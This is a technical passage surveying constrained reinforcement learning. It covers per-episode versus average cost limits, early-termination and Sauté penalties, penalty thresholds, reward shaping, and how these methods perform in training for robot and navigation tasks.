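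Suppose that a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends beyond a wall, and that its budget is zero. If it always aims for a point five standard deviations of noise from the wall, it crosses about three times in ten million steps, which gives a probability of about 0.03% of crossing in a 1,000-step episode. At three standard deviations, that probability is 74%. Keeping further away lowers the risk but never removes it. A budget of 25 doesn't remove the risk of exceeding the budget either, because 26 crossings in one episode are extremely unlikely but still possible.

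Under the infinite penalty, every policy in this task has a value of $-\infty$, so a policy that keeps the robot well clear of the wall is formally no better than one that drives it through the wall.

A finite penalty restores the distinction, but the agent then solves another problem. With early termination and no discounting, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{reward until termination}] + r_e\, \mathbb{P}_\pi(C > d).$$

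The termination reward sets the weight of a penalty on the probability of going over budget. A Lagrangian method would handle a chance constraint with the same kind of penalty, but it would adjust the weight to reach a chosen probability, whereas here the designer fixes the weight in advance.

Suppose the long route in the two-route example isn't entirely safe either. The short route gives a reward of 10 with a 5% chance of a cost of 1, the long route gives 8 with a 1% chance of the same cost, and the budget is zero. No policy meets the almost-sure constraint. With a termination reward of $-P$, the short route is worth $10 - 0.05P$ and the long route $8 - 0.01P$, so the agent takes the short route if $P$ is below 50 and the long route if it is above. However large $P$ is, the agent still exceeds the budget in at least 1% of episodes. If the constraint instead limits expected cost to 0.02,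 the best policy takes the short route 25% of the time and has an expected reward of 8.5.

In the Sauté MDP, discounting adds another distortion. If $\tau$ is the step at which the penalties start, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t<\tau}\gamma^t r_t\Big] - \frac{n}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^\tau\big],$$

where $\gamma^\tau$ counts as zero if the agent never overspends. At $\gamma = 0.99$, overspending at step 500 counts for only 0.7% as much as overspending at the start. If overspending can't be ruled out, an agent with a very large $n$ will try to postpone it as well as to make it less likely. The almost-sure constraint makes no such distinction between early and late violations.

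### Working out the smallest safe budget

A designer can work out in advance which actions might lead the agent to exceed its budget, instead of penalising it for doing so. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) separates identifying safe actions from finding those that yield the most reward. The agent receives a damage signal alongside the reward, and an algorithm based on Q-learning (a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state) uses this signal to identify unsafe actions.

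*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to budgets above zero. Each step causes either one unit of damage or none, and the total must stay within a budget $\Delta$ with probability one. In the paper's example, going left earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, while going right ends the episode. The best policy goes left $\Delta$ times and then right, so here too the agent has to remember how much damage it has already caused.

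Their main tool is the minimal budget $k_*(s,a)$, the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can safely take action $a$ in state $s$ and carry on from there. It satisfies

$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s':\, P(s' \mid s,a) > 0} \Big[ \mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a') \Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_d$ is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The agent needs enough budget for the worst next state that could occur, assuming that it then continues as cautiously as possible. An action is safe exactly when the remaining budget is at least $k_*(s,a)$.

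The equation has many solutions, because adding 1 to every value of one solution gives another. Castellano and colleagues prove that applying the equation repeatedly, starting with all values at zero, leads to the right one. The values never fall during this process, so an action is certainly unsafe once its value passes $\Delta$. If the value of every action in the starting state passes $\Delta$, no safe policy exists, a fact that a finite penalty doesn't reveal.

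Probabilities affect the equation only by whether they are above zero. Suppose an action is harmless 99.9% of the time but otherwise causes a skid with two units of damage. Its minimal budget is 2, the same as if the skid were certain, so an agent with one unit left may not take it.

This makes the minimal budget fairly cheap to learn, because the learner only has to see each possible transition once and doesn't have to estimate how likely it is. If every possible transition has a probability of at least $\mu$, then

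$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}$$

samples of each state and action are enough to find them all with probability $1-\delta$. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\mu = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this comes to about 1,600 samples for each action in each state, or 640,000 in total. But if the rarest transition has a probability of one in a million, the requirement rises to 16 million samples for each action in each state. Rare accidents are often the ones that matter most, and a learner that has never seen one will treat it as impossible. The procedure also requires a sampler that can try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so it suits a simulator much better than a real machine.

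Castellano and colleagues compared the two kinds of constraint on the left-or-right task. With $\Delta = 5$, the best policy under the almost-sure constraint always causes exactly 5 units of damage. Under an expected limit of 5, their best policy goes left with probability $5/6$ at every step. Its average damage is also 5, but it causes more than 5 units in about 33% of episodes and more than 20 in about 2%. To keep 99% of its episodes within 5 units, the agent would have to lower its probability of going left to 0.46, which would reduce its average reward from 5 to 0.87.

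This variation comes at least as much from the agent's lack of memory as from the expected constraint, which they blame for it. Going left exactly five times also has an average damage of 5 and earns the same average reward, so the expected constraint permits the variation but doesn't require it. An agent trained on averages usually has no memory of past costs because it can reach the best average without one, but without that memory it can't avoid the variation.

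### Why exact per-episode limits are hard to compute

McMahan and Zhu study the anytime constraint, which requires the running total cost to stay within the budget at every step with probability one. It is the same as the almost-sure constraint unless costs can be negative, as when a vehicle refuels.

Finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and no randomness. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. At each step, the agent is offered one item and either takes it or leaves it. The item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost, and the bag's weight limit is the budget.

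An expected constraint is easier to optimize under than a per-episode one, as a small example shows. A bag has a capacity of 10, and three items have values of 10, 9 and 8 and weights of 6, 5 and 5. Under the expected constraint, the agent adds items in order of value per unit of weight, so it always takes the second item and takes the first in five episodes out of six. The average weight is exactly 10 and the average value is 17.3, but the bag is overweight whenever it holds both items. Under the per-episode constraint, the best choice is the second and third items, with a total value of 17. To find it, the agent has to compare combinations of items, and the number of combinations doubles with each item added.

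McMahan and Zhu show that randomising doesn't help under an anytime constraint, because for every randomised policy there is a deterministic one that earns at least as much without exceeding the costs the randomised policy could incur. They also show that the best achievable value can jump when the budget changes slightly. In the original two-route example, the best value is 8 at a budget of 0.99 and 10 at a budget of 1, whereas under an expected constraint it rises gradually with the budget.

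Their exact algorithm adds the running total to the state, as Sauté does, but removes unsafe actions instead of penalising them. It starts from the initial state with a total of zero. For each combination of state and total, it allows only actions whose cost can't exceed the remaining budget, then adds the combinations those actions can lead to. An ordinary method solves the resulting task. Some combinations have no allowed action, and planning backwards from the end gives them a value of $-\infty$. If the starting state also has this value, the algorithm reports that the problem is infeasible. It requires knowledge of which costs each action can incur, which a Sauté agent learns only by exceeding the budget.

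The time this takes depends on how many different totals can occur. If each step costs 0 or 1, n steps can produce at most n + 1 totals. With finely measured costs, the number of totals can double at every step. When McMahan and Zhu tested the exact algorithm on random knapsack tasks with costs between 0 and 1, it took about a minute with only 15 steps. The hardness result therefore matters less for benchmarks that count collisions than for tasks that measure fuel or force precisely.

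For the harder cases, the algorithm rounds each cost down to a multiple of a small unit, which leaves fewer distinct totals to track. This underestimates the total cost by at most one unit per step. With a unit of $\epsilon/H$, the policy gets at least as much reward as the best safe policy and never exceeds the budget by more than $\epsilon$. A version allowed to exceed the budget by up to 10% solved 100-step tasks in about 2 seconds.

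If the original budget must hold exactly, the designer can run the same algorithm with a budget reduced by $\epsilon$. This guarantees safety but may lose a lot of reward, because the value can jump with a small change in budget. For example, a vehicle that needs a full tank of 50 litres can't make the trip on 49.9. The loss was small in the random tasks, where the strict and slightly over-budget versions earned similar rewards even in the worst of ten trials at each of five lengths.

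With two or more constraints, even finding a policy that meets all of them is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a safe policy, even a poor one, in every such task unless P = NP. Allowing a small overrun keeps the problem tractable if the number of constraints is fixed and the costs aren't too large, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of constraints.

### Choosing between an average and a per-episode limit

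An average budget suits harm that adds up across episodes. If the cost is a delivery robot's tyre wear or electricity use, the owner pays for the yearly total and has little reason to care how it is divided between trips. A per-episode limit would force the robot to give up a long, profitable trip even if its other trips were short. An average budget can also be met in many tasks where a per-episode budget can't, and its solution changes gradually with the budget, so a small error in choosing $d$ does limited damage.

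The case for per-episode limits is strongest when a surplus in one episode can't make up for a shortage in another. McMahan and Zhu point out that a car needs enough fuel on every trip, not just on average. A patient who receives a double dose of a drug isn't helped when another patient receives none. Choosing a smaller average budget to be safe doesn't solve this, because the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one that respects the per-episode limit, as McMahan and Zhu show.

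Sootla and colleagues motivate the almost-sure constraint with aircraft, which should ideally land safely with probability one, since 0.99 may not be enough. They also concede that the constraint can be too restrictive for some applications. Their example arguably supports a chance constraint with a very small $\delta$ instead. No landing procedure is safe in every possible gust, so a strict almost-sure limit would rule out flying, whereas passengers need a failure probability far below 1%. A finite penalty pushes an agent toward a lower failure probability, but the designer can't set that probability directly. To get at most one failed landing in ten million, the designer would have to find the penalty that produces that rate and check that the trained agent achieves it.

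## How large the penalty must be and what reward shaping can change

The designer must choose the termination reward $r_e$ in early termination and the overspending penalty $n$ in the Sauté MDP. If the penalty is too small, the agent exceeds the budget whenever doing so increases its expected return. The proofs for both methods assume only that the penalty is large enough, or infinite. In practice, the penalty needed depends on how random the task is, how long a violation takes to happen once it has become unavoidable, and whether ordinary rewards are positive or negative.

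### No single penalty covers every risk

In the two-route example, suppose that an accident on the short route ends the episode before the agent collects the 10. The long route still pays 8. If the probability of an accident is $q$, the short route is worth $10(1-q) + q\,r_e$, so the agent avoids it only if

$$r_e < 10 - \frac{2}{q}.$$

| Risk on the short route | $r_e$ must be below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0 |
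| 5% | −30 |
| 1% | −190 |
| 0.1% | −1,990 |
| One in a million | −1,999,990 |

When the risk is above 20%, losing the 10 is enough of a deterrent, so $r_e$ can be zero. As the risk shrinks, the threshold falls without limit, so no finite penalty works for every risk level.

The formula also gives the risk that an agent will accept for a given penalty, which is $2/(10 - r_e)$. With $r_e = -10$, the agent takes the short route at any risk below 10%. With $r_e = -1{,}000$, it does so only below about 0.2%. If the short route paid 20, however, the agent with $r_e = -1{,}000$ would accept a risk of up to 1.2%. So if a designer sets one penalty for a whole task, the agent will accept more risk wherever it has more to gain.

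If a task has finitely many states and actions, and some policy is completely safe, a large enough penalty exists. There are then finitely many deterministic policies, so one of the unsafe ones must have the smallest risk. But to set the penalty, the designer has to know how likely the rarest accident is, and rare accidents are the hardest to measure. A robot that can choose how closely it passes a hazard may have no smallest risk. Each centimetre closer saves a little time, and for any fixed penalty, there is a distance beyond which the added risk is too small for the penalty to outweigh the time saved.

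### Thresholds when nothing is random

If neither the environment nor the policy is random, each policy either breaks the limit or doesn't, and a finite penalty can be enough. The remaining difficulty is that discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that hasn't hit a pedestrian yet but is approaching too fast for any action to prevent the collision. They call such a state irrecoverable, and the agent has to avoid it even though the penalty only comes later.

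They assume that once the agent enters an irrecoverable state, a violation follows within $H^*$ steps whatever the agent does. For the car, $H^*$ is at most the time it needs to brake to a standstill. After the violation, the agent receives $-n$ at every step forever, as in a Sauté MDP. Ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$.

An agent that takes an unsafe action can at best earn $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps before the penalties start. An agent that stays safe earns at least $r_{\min}$ forever. Staying safe is therefore always better if

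$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - n\,\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma} < \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma},$$

which rearranges to

$$n > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the thresholds are:

| Longest delay $H^*$ | Penalty per step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 steps | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 steps | 151 | about 15,100 |

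An agent can earn at most 100 in this task. A modest penalty is enough for a short delay, but a long delay needs a penalty far larger than any other reward or penalty in the task.

The same argument applies to a deterministic Sauté MDP if "state" means the ordinary state together with the remaining budget. Delays may then be much longer than in the car example. A vehicle that has driven too far to reach any filling station can keep driving for hours before its tank is empty, and all that time counts towards $H^*$.

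Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a similar result for a single penalty $P$ that the agent receives when it fails. They call a state viable if the agent can avoid failure forever from there. If the time to failure from every other state is at most $T_f$, then any penalty above the following value is enough:

$$P^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[\bar r_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\bar r_{\text{out}} - \underline r_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - \underline V\right].$$

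Here $\bar r_U$ is the highest reward in a non-viable state, $\bar r_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for an action that doesn't lead to a viable state, and $\underline r_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for one that does. $\underline V$ is the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe policy.

With the same rewards, a delay of 10 steps and $\underline V = 0$, the formula gives about 12.7, close to the 10.6 above. If every viable state is worth at least 50, the last term makes the result negative, and the agent needs no penalty because it would already lose so much future reward by failing. A designer can rarely calculate $P^*$ exactly, because that requires knowing which states are viable and what they are worth. But Massiani and colleagues also prove that every penalty above $P^*$ leads to the same best behaviour in viable states, so in theory a designer can choose a very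 large one.

Both results depend on the bounded delay, which is a stronger assumption than it seems. A pendulum with no motor, balanced almost upright, takes longer to fall the closer it starts to the exact balance point, and there is no upper limit on that time. Massiani and colleagues note that their assumption rules out this kind of smooth motion in continuous time. They argue that such models are often wrong about the last moments before balance is lost, and that a bound on the time to failure can be more realistic than the model.

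Neither result extends to a constraint that permits some risk. As in the two-route example, a fixed penalty can at best make the agent indifferent among all mixes of safe and risky actions, including the right one. Massiani and colleagues conclude from a similar example that penalties alone are poorly suited to such constraints.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random transitions, but it doesn't work. They count an action as safe if its risk of ever leading to a violation is below some level, and they look for a penalty at which the worst safe action still beats the best unsafe one. A safe action may carry almost the permitted risk, so a larger penalty lowers the bound on its value too, and lowers it faster than the bound for the unsafe action. This makes the denominator in their formula negative, which should have reversed the inequality, and no penalty satisfies the corrected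 condition.

### What a very large penalty costs

Even if larger penalties never change the best policy, the experiments suggest that an enormous penalty is a poor choice, because an algorithm has to learn the policy from a limited number of noisy samples.

Sun and colleagues used a termination reward of $r_e = -10$ in their mazes and $r_e = -1$ in their other tasks, and warned that a very low value could make the agent overcautious. They tested several values on the point robot, the simulated car and the apple-gathering task. Lower termination rewards led to lower costs and slightly lower task rewards, with or without the recurrent network.

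Thomas and colleagues found a similar trade-off with simulated robots that must not fall over. Their algorithm learns a model of the robot's motion and uses it to predict ten steps ahead. It normally sets the penalty with the formula above, using the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. When they fixed the penalty by hand instead, larger penalties substantially reduced violations, but the agent's reward rose more slowly.

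These two results probably have different causes. Sun and colleagues' navigation tasks contain randomness, so changing $r_e$ changes which risks are worth taking and therefore which policy is best. The best policy itself then earns less reward. Thomas and colleagues' theory covers deterministic tasks, in which a penalty above the threshold leaves the best policy unchanged. Reward would rise more slowly there because the agent avoids actions that might be unsafe until it has learned more about them.

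The Sauté experiments varied $n$ over a much wider range, from 0 to 100,000. They used the double pendulum with a budget of 40, for which Sootla and colleagues normally set $n = 200$. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying episodes with a high safety cost. At 10,000 and 100,000, these outliers became more common again, as did outliers in task performance. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary task signal lies between zero and one. They add that the differences between settings were not large, so the experiment supports a moderate penalty but does not show that performance is very sensitive to it.

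Numerical problems are plausible, as a rough calculation shows. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 100,000 per step gives overspent states a value of −10 million, while ordinary rewards can add up to at most 100. The same network has to estimate both, and an error of 0.01% in the value of an overspent state is 1,000, ten times the range of ordinary values. Such errors can spread to nearby states that are within budget.

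Random accidents also make the two routes hard to compare. Suppose the short route has a 0.1% risk of an accident and $r_e = -2{,}000$, just enough to make the long route better. About 90% of 100-trip batches contain no accident, so the short route appears to be worth 10. In a batch with one accident, the average is about −10. Both estimates are far from the true value of 7.99, and the agent needs tens of millions of trips to distinguish that value from the long route's 8.

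Massiani and colleagues expect the same trade-off. They write that an arbitrarily large penalty may lead to poor exploration or a badly conditioned numerical problem, and that the smallest sufficient penalty is probably best. Some classical optimisation methods start with a small penalty and adjust it step by step for the same reason.

### When ending the episode is a relief

In the cases so far, ending the episode has lowered the agent's return, but it raises the return if ordinary rewards are negative, because the agent avoids the negative rewards still to come.

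Suppose an episode has three steps with a reward of −1 each, and a violation ends the episode with $r_e = 0$. An agent that behaves safely receives −3 in total. An agent that breaks the limit at the first step receives −1, so it does better by ending the episode early. To prevent this, $r_e$ must be below −2. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it would have to be below −999.

In *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022) trained a controller for Atalante, a motorised exoskeleton that supports a person's legs, to keep its balance when pushed. An episode ended if the pelvis dropped too low, the feet came within 2 cm of each other, or the motors used more than 3 kilowatts, among other conditions. The researchers warn that ending episodes this way makes the agent cautious as long as rewards are always positive, but that otherwise the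 agent tends to end episodes on purpose. They didn't test the second half of this claim, but the arithmetic supports it.

Their reward is positive by construction. Each term measures an error $c_i$, such as the distance of the joints from their reference position, and converts it to

$$K(c_i) = \exp(-\kappa_i c_i^2),$$

where $\kappa_i$ sets how quickly the reward fades as the error grows. The result is close to 1 for a small error and close to 0 for a large one, but never negative. A robot in an awkward position therefore still gains by staying upright. If the researchers had subtracted the errors directly, a robot far from its reference position might have gained by falling.

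A simpler remedy is a survival bonus, a fixed reward $b$ for every step before termination. With a bonus of 2 in the three-step example, each step is worth +1. The safe agent now receives 3 and the agent that violates at the first step receives 1. If an episode of at most $H$ steps ends at step $h$, its return with the bonus is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{h} (r_t + b) = \sum_{t=1}^{h} r_t \;-\; b\,(H-h) \;+\; bH.$$

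The last term is the same for every policy. A survival bonus is therefore equivalent to a penalty of $b$ for each step the agent misses, or to a Sauté penalty of $n = b$ that starts one step after the violation. The bonus has the same weakness in a task with a time limit, because a violation near the end is penalized very little. It can also do harm if reaching the goal ends the episode, since the agent then earns more by delaying success.

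A bonus can even be the whole reward. In one version of the exoskeleton training, Duburcq and colleagues replaced all their reward terms with +1 per step. Training went about as well for the first 25 million steps, then slowed, and the final policy was slightly worse. The termination conditions had evidently provided much of the information about how to stand.

Standard benchmarks for simulated walking already include such a bonus. It adds up to 1,000 over a full episode for the Hopper and Walker robots and 5,000 for the Humanoid. An agent that seems to have learned to stay upright for safety may therefore just be collecting the bonus. Thomas and colleagues removed it so that the task reward would not implicitly include the safety goal. Sun and colleagues removed it during training so that they could fairly compare rewards with and without early termination, since every episode earns the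 full bonus when there is no early termination.

The lava mazes show how the sign of the reward can affect the choice of $r_e$. The agent receives −0.1 for every step it is not at the goal, so an agent that never finds the goal in 32 steps receives −3.2. With $r_e = -1$, such an agent would do better to step into the lava if it had more than 11 steps left. With $r_e = -10$, the value Sun and colleagues used there, stepping into the lava is always worse than continuing.

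The last term in Thomas and colleagues' formula, $-r_{\max}$, accounts for the sign of the rewards. With a delay of 10 steps, the threshold is 0.11 per step (10.6 as a single penalty) when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and 1.11 per step (about 111 as a single penalty) when they lie between −1 and 0. When rewards lie between 10 and 11, the threshold is about −9.9 per step, so the agent would stay safe even if it received 9.8 at every step after a violation.

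In the Sauté ablation, the effect of a zero penalty ($n = 0$) depends on whether the task signal is a reward or a cost. The signal seems to act as a reward, although Sootla and colleagues call it a cost, which the agent should minimise. Their formula for it in the single pendulum is highest when the pendulum is upright, which is the goal of the task, and the notes on their code assume a minimum reward of zero. If the double pendulum works in the same way, $n = 0$ means that the agent earns nothing more after overspending, so the first setting in the ablation is already a mild deterrent. If the signal were a cost, $n = 0$ would give an overspent agent the best possible result at every remaining step, and the agent should overspend as early as possible.

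### Why potential-based shaping cannot enforce a constraint

Adding a bonus or a penalty to the reward is a form of reward shaping. Designers often use shaping to speed up learning, for example by rewarding a robot for getting closer to its goal. The danger is that the extra reward changes which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, that gives each state a number, and replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

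$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

By their theorem, this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The reason is that almost all the added terms cancel. Over the first $T$ steps they add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If $\Phi$ is bounded and the task never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the start state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

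Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best, even when it is designed to keep an agent out of an unsafe state. Suppose the unsafe state has a potential of −100 and all others have zero. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent loses 99 when it enters the unsafe state, but it receives $0.99 \times (-100) + 100 = 1$ for every step it remains there. Discounted back to the moment of entry, these rewards add up to exactly 99 if it stays forever. If it leaves, the reward for leaving makes up the difference. Early in training, the shaping may still discourage the agent from entering, because it hasn't yet learned about the later rewards.

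Under a tight constraint, the best policy for the original reward breaks the limit, so a penalty that enforces the constraint has to change the best policy. By the theorem, potential-based shaping can't do that, so the penalty must violate one of the theorem's conditions. Early termination does this by stopping the episode. If the agent loses 99 on entering the end state, it never gets that back. For the theorem to hold in tasks that end, the end state must have a potential of zero, and then the agent gets no lasting penalty for reaching it. The Sauté penalty breaks the conditions more directly, since the agent receives $-n$ at every step after overspending and never gets any of it back.

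Under a loose constraint, the best policy already satisfies the limit, so the designer does not need to change that policy. Potential-based shaping could then help an agent learn to avoid falling without making its final policy overcautious.

### A penalty that grows with the accumulated violation

Yu and colleagues' algorithm for average constraints uses potential differences and still enforces a constraint, because one term doesn't cancel. For an accumulated violation $z$, their Huber potential is

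$$\Phi(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } z \le 0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{\Lambda z^2}{2W} & \text{if } 0 < z \le W,\\[6pt] \Lambda\left(z - \dfrac{W}{2}\right) & \text{if } z > W, \end{cases}$$

and the reward for a step that changes $z$ to $z'$ is $r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z')$. This is potential-based shaping with the potential $-\Phi$ and no discounting. The run starts at $z_1 = 0$, where $\Phi$ is zero, so after $T$ steps the total is

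$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t - \Phi(z_{T+1}).$$

The final term would vanish in an endless discounted task. Here the run is finite and undiscounted, so the term remains and makes up the entire penalty. An agent that exceeds the limit by an average of $v$ per step ends the run with a total violation of $vT$. For long runs, the penalty is about $\Lambda v T$, or $\Lambda v$ per step.

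The slope $\Lambda$ must therefore exceed the most reward that the agent can gain from one unit of violation. Yu and colleagues assume that some policy satisfies the constraint by at least a known margin $m$ per step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each step under that policy offsets $m$ units of violation and loses at most 1 in reward. The agent can then gain at most $1/m$ in reward from one unit of violation, so they set $\Lambda = 2/m$. Unlike the thresholds for per-episode limits, this threshold works in random tasks, because the constraint is on an average and a rare accident adds little to it. But the designer must know $m$ in advance.

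The width $W$, which they set to $\sqrt{T}$, determines how gradually the penalty sets in. For a run of 10,000 steps with $m = 0.1$, $\Lambda$ is 20 and $W$ is 100. The cost of one more unit of violation then depends on how much the agent has already accumulated:

| Violation so far | Huber potential | Purely quadratic potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
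| 100 | 20 | 20.1 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 200.1 |

The penalty adapts to the agent's record much like a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the agent exceeds its budget. But each change in a multiplier changes the reward function, so the agent has to keep relearning the value of each state. With the Huber potential, the reward function on the enlarged state is fixed from the start, and only $z$ changes. Yu and colleagues attribute their better guarantee to this. The straight part of the Huber curve also helps, because with a quadratic potential the reward for a single step could become very large late in a long run, which would weaken the learning guarantee. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* had earlier combined an augmented state with a reward penalty for limits on the cost of an episode.

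The proof that both the lost reward and the violation are of order $\sqrt{T}$ follows from the equation for the total. Regret here compares the agent with the best policy that meets the constraint. An ordinary learning algorithm on the rewritten task guarantees, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, that

$$\text{Regret}(T) + \Phi(z_{T+1}) \le \text{a constant} \times \sqrt{T}.$$

Since $\Phi$ is never negative, the bound on regret follows immediately. Bounding the violation takes one more step, because an agent that breaks the constraint can earn more than the best permitted policy and so have negative regret. Each unit of violation can lower the regret by at most about $1/m$, but on the straight part of the curve it raises $\Phi$ by $2/m$. The sum of regret and $\Phi$ therefore grows by at least $1/m$ per unit, so the violation can't exceed order $\sqrt{T}$ either. With a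 slope below the threshold, the agent could offset the penalty with extra reward and the argument would fail.

An average violation of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ per step tends to zero, but the constants are large. Both bounds contain the factor $|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|$. With 100 states and 4 actions this is 40,000, and even if every other factor were 1, the bound on the violation would exceed the largest possible violation for the first 1.6 billion steps. The algorithm learned much faster than that when Yu and colleagues ran it ten times for 32,000 steps on a small chain of states where the most rewarding actions broke the constraint. Its regret and violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps. One of the earlier algorithms in the comparison earned more than the best permitted policy, but its violation grew in proportion to the number of steps.

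## What happens during training: learning speed and violations

Ending an episode at the first violation saves steps, but the agent also sees less of the task, which Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. In their example, an agent moves at random from the centre of a map with lava on it. The agent visits a much smaller part of the map when touching the lava ends the episode than when it can ignore the lava.

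A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. In Sun and colleagues' mazes, the agent starts in the centre, and the goal is at the right edge, at least 8 steps away. If an untrained agent has a 10% chance of touching lava at each step, only 43% of its episodes last 8 steps, and only 3% last the full 32. Until the agent learns to survive near the start, it gets little experience of anything further away. The prediction of faster learning in Corollary 1 assumes an algorithm that explores systematically, but the algorithms in these experiments explore mostly by adding randomness to their actions.

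### A network with a short memory

Sun and colleagues' answer to limited state visitation is a change to the learner. They start from TD3, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience. TD3 trains one network, the actor, to choose actions, and two others, the critics, to estimate the return that an action will bring. To these they add a "context model", an idea from meta-learning, where researchers train an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. A small recurrent network reads the last $L$ steps and condenses them into a short list of numbers $z$:

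$$z = \mathcal{C}\big(s_{t-L}, a_{t-L}, r_{t-L}, \dots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}\big).$$

The actor and the critics receive $z$ as an extra input, so the policy becomes $\pi(s, z_a)$ and the estimated return becomes $Q(s, a, z_c)$. The subscripts mark the separate recurrent networks for the actor and the critics, which worked better than a shared one. A history of three steps was enough in the mazes, and replacing the recurrent network with a transformer did not improve results.

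The researchers treat each starting position as a separate task. They hope the agent will apply what it learns in the states it visits often to states it has hardly seen.

In the mazes, the agent receives 30 for every step it spends at the goal. The number of training runs, out of ten, in which each method learned to reach the goal was:

| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination with context model | 10 | 8 |
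| TD3 | 2 | 2 |
| CPO | 4 | 0 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 3 | 1 |

The gap between the first row and the other three is too large to be luck. The other three are so close that ten runs aren't enough to rank them.

The cause of the gap is harder to identify because the methods differ in several ways at once. CPO and Lagrangian PPO discard their data after each update, and the maze runs lasted only about 100,000 steps, which favours an algorithm that reuses old experience. The most informative comparison is with TD3. If plain TD3 also trained with early termination, as it did in some of the paper's other tests, then termination without the context model succeeded in only 2 of 10 runs, and the context model accounts for the additional successes. The maze experiments did not test a context model without termination.

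### Separating termination from the context model

In a second test, Sun and colleagues varied only the starting position. The agent started either at the centre of the map every time or anywhere on it with equal probability. With the fixed start, which limits what the agent sees, the context model did much better than plain TD3.

The agent only needs to know its position in this task, so a memory of earlier steps can't improve the best policy. The researchers conclude that the context model helps by generalising better to unfamiliar states. This is plausible, but the test doesn't rule out that the history also changes how the agent explores. The context model also beat plain TD3 on 13 of 16 standard control benchmarks without a safety budget, so at least some of its advantage is a general improvement to TD3.

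The simulated walking tasks come closest to separating the effect of early termination from that of the context model. The researchers trained both learners, with and without termination, on three robots that had to move forward without falling. Both learned to walk with termination, the context model faster, but neither did without it. Termination was therefore essential in these tasks, while the context model was helpful but not necessary. In the mazes, termination alone seems to have achieved little.

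A difference between the two kinds of task could explain this. A rule against falling is a loose constraint, and the robot can learn everything it needs while upright. It can improve one stride at a time, and each improvement lengthens the episode. In a maze, the agent has to get past the lava before it sees any reward for reaching the goal, so short episodes can keep it from finding that reward.

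### Low costs in short episodes

Sun and colleagues also report the highest reward and a low cost for their method in the point-robot, car and apple-gathering tasks (PointGoal, CarGoal and PointGather). In these tasks they used the tightened rule, which ends an episode at the first cost, so their method's costs are hard to compare with those of the other methods.

Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of incurring one unit of cost at each step. Its expected cost over a full episode of 1,000 steps is 10. If the episode ends at the first cost, the same policy lasts about 100 steps on average and has an expected cost of just under 1. Early termination therefore lowers the expected cost per episode about tenfold without making the policy any safer per step.

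The other methods were also allowed a higher cost. The budget in PointGoal is 25, so a method that finishes at a cost of 25 meets the constraint as well as one that finishes at 1. A lower cost is still useful if it doesn't reduce reward.

Ending episodes early gives the agent less time to collect reward. If the reported rewards come from these shortened episodes, they understate what a policy trained with early termination could earn. A fair comparison would run every trained policy for the full episode, even after it incurs a cost, and report its total reward and total cost. Sun and colleagues don't say whether their test episodes continued after a cost. The same doubt applies to their finding that the tightened version of the car task had a lower cost than the version with the remaining budget in the state, since an episode of the second version may continue until it reaches 50 units of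 cost.

### Why a violation is not a time limit

Episodes in these experiments end when the agent violates the constraint or when time runs out. A learning algorithm has to treat these two endings differently, as Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*.

Most modern algorithms train a critic by bootstrapping. After each step, they move the critic's estimate for the current state towards a target, which is the reward plus the critic's own estimate for the next state. When a violation ends the episode, nothing follows, so the target is only the reward of that step and the termination reward:

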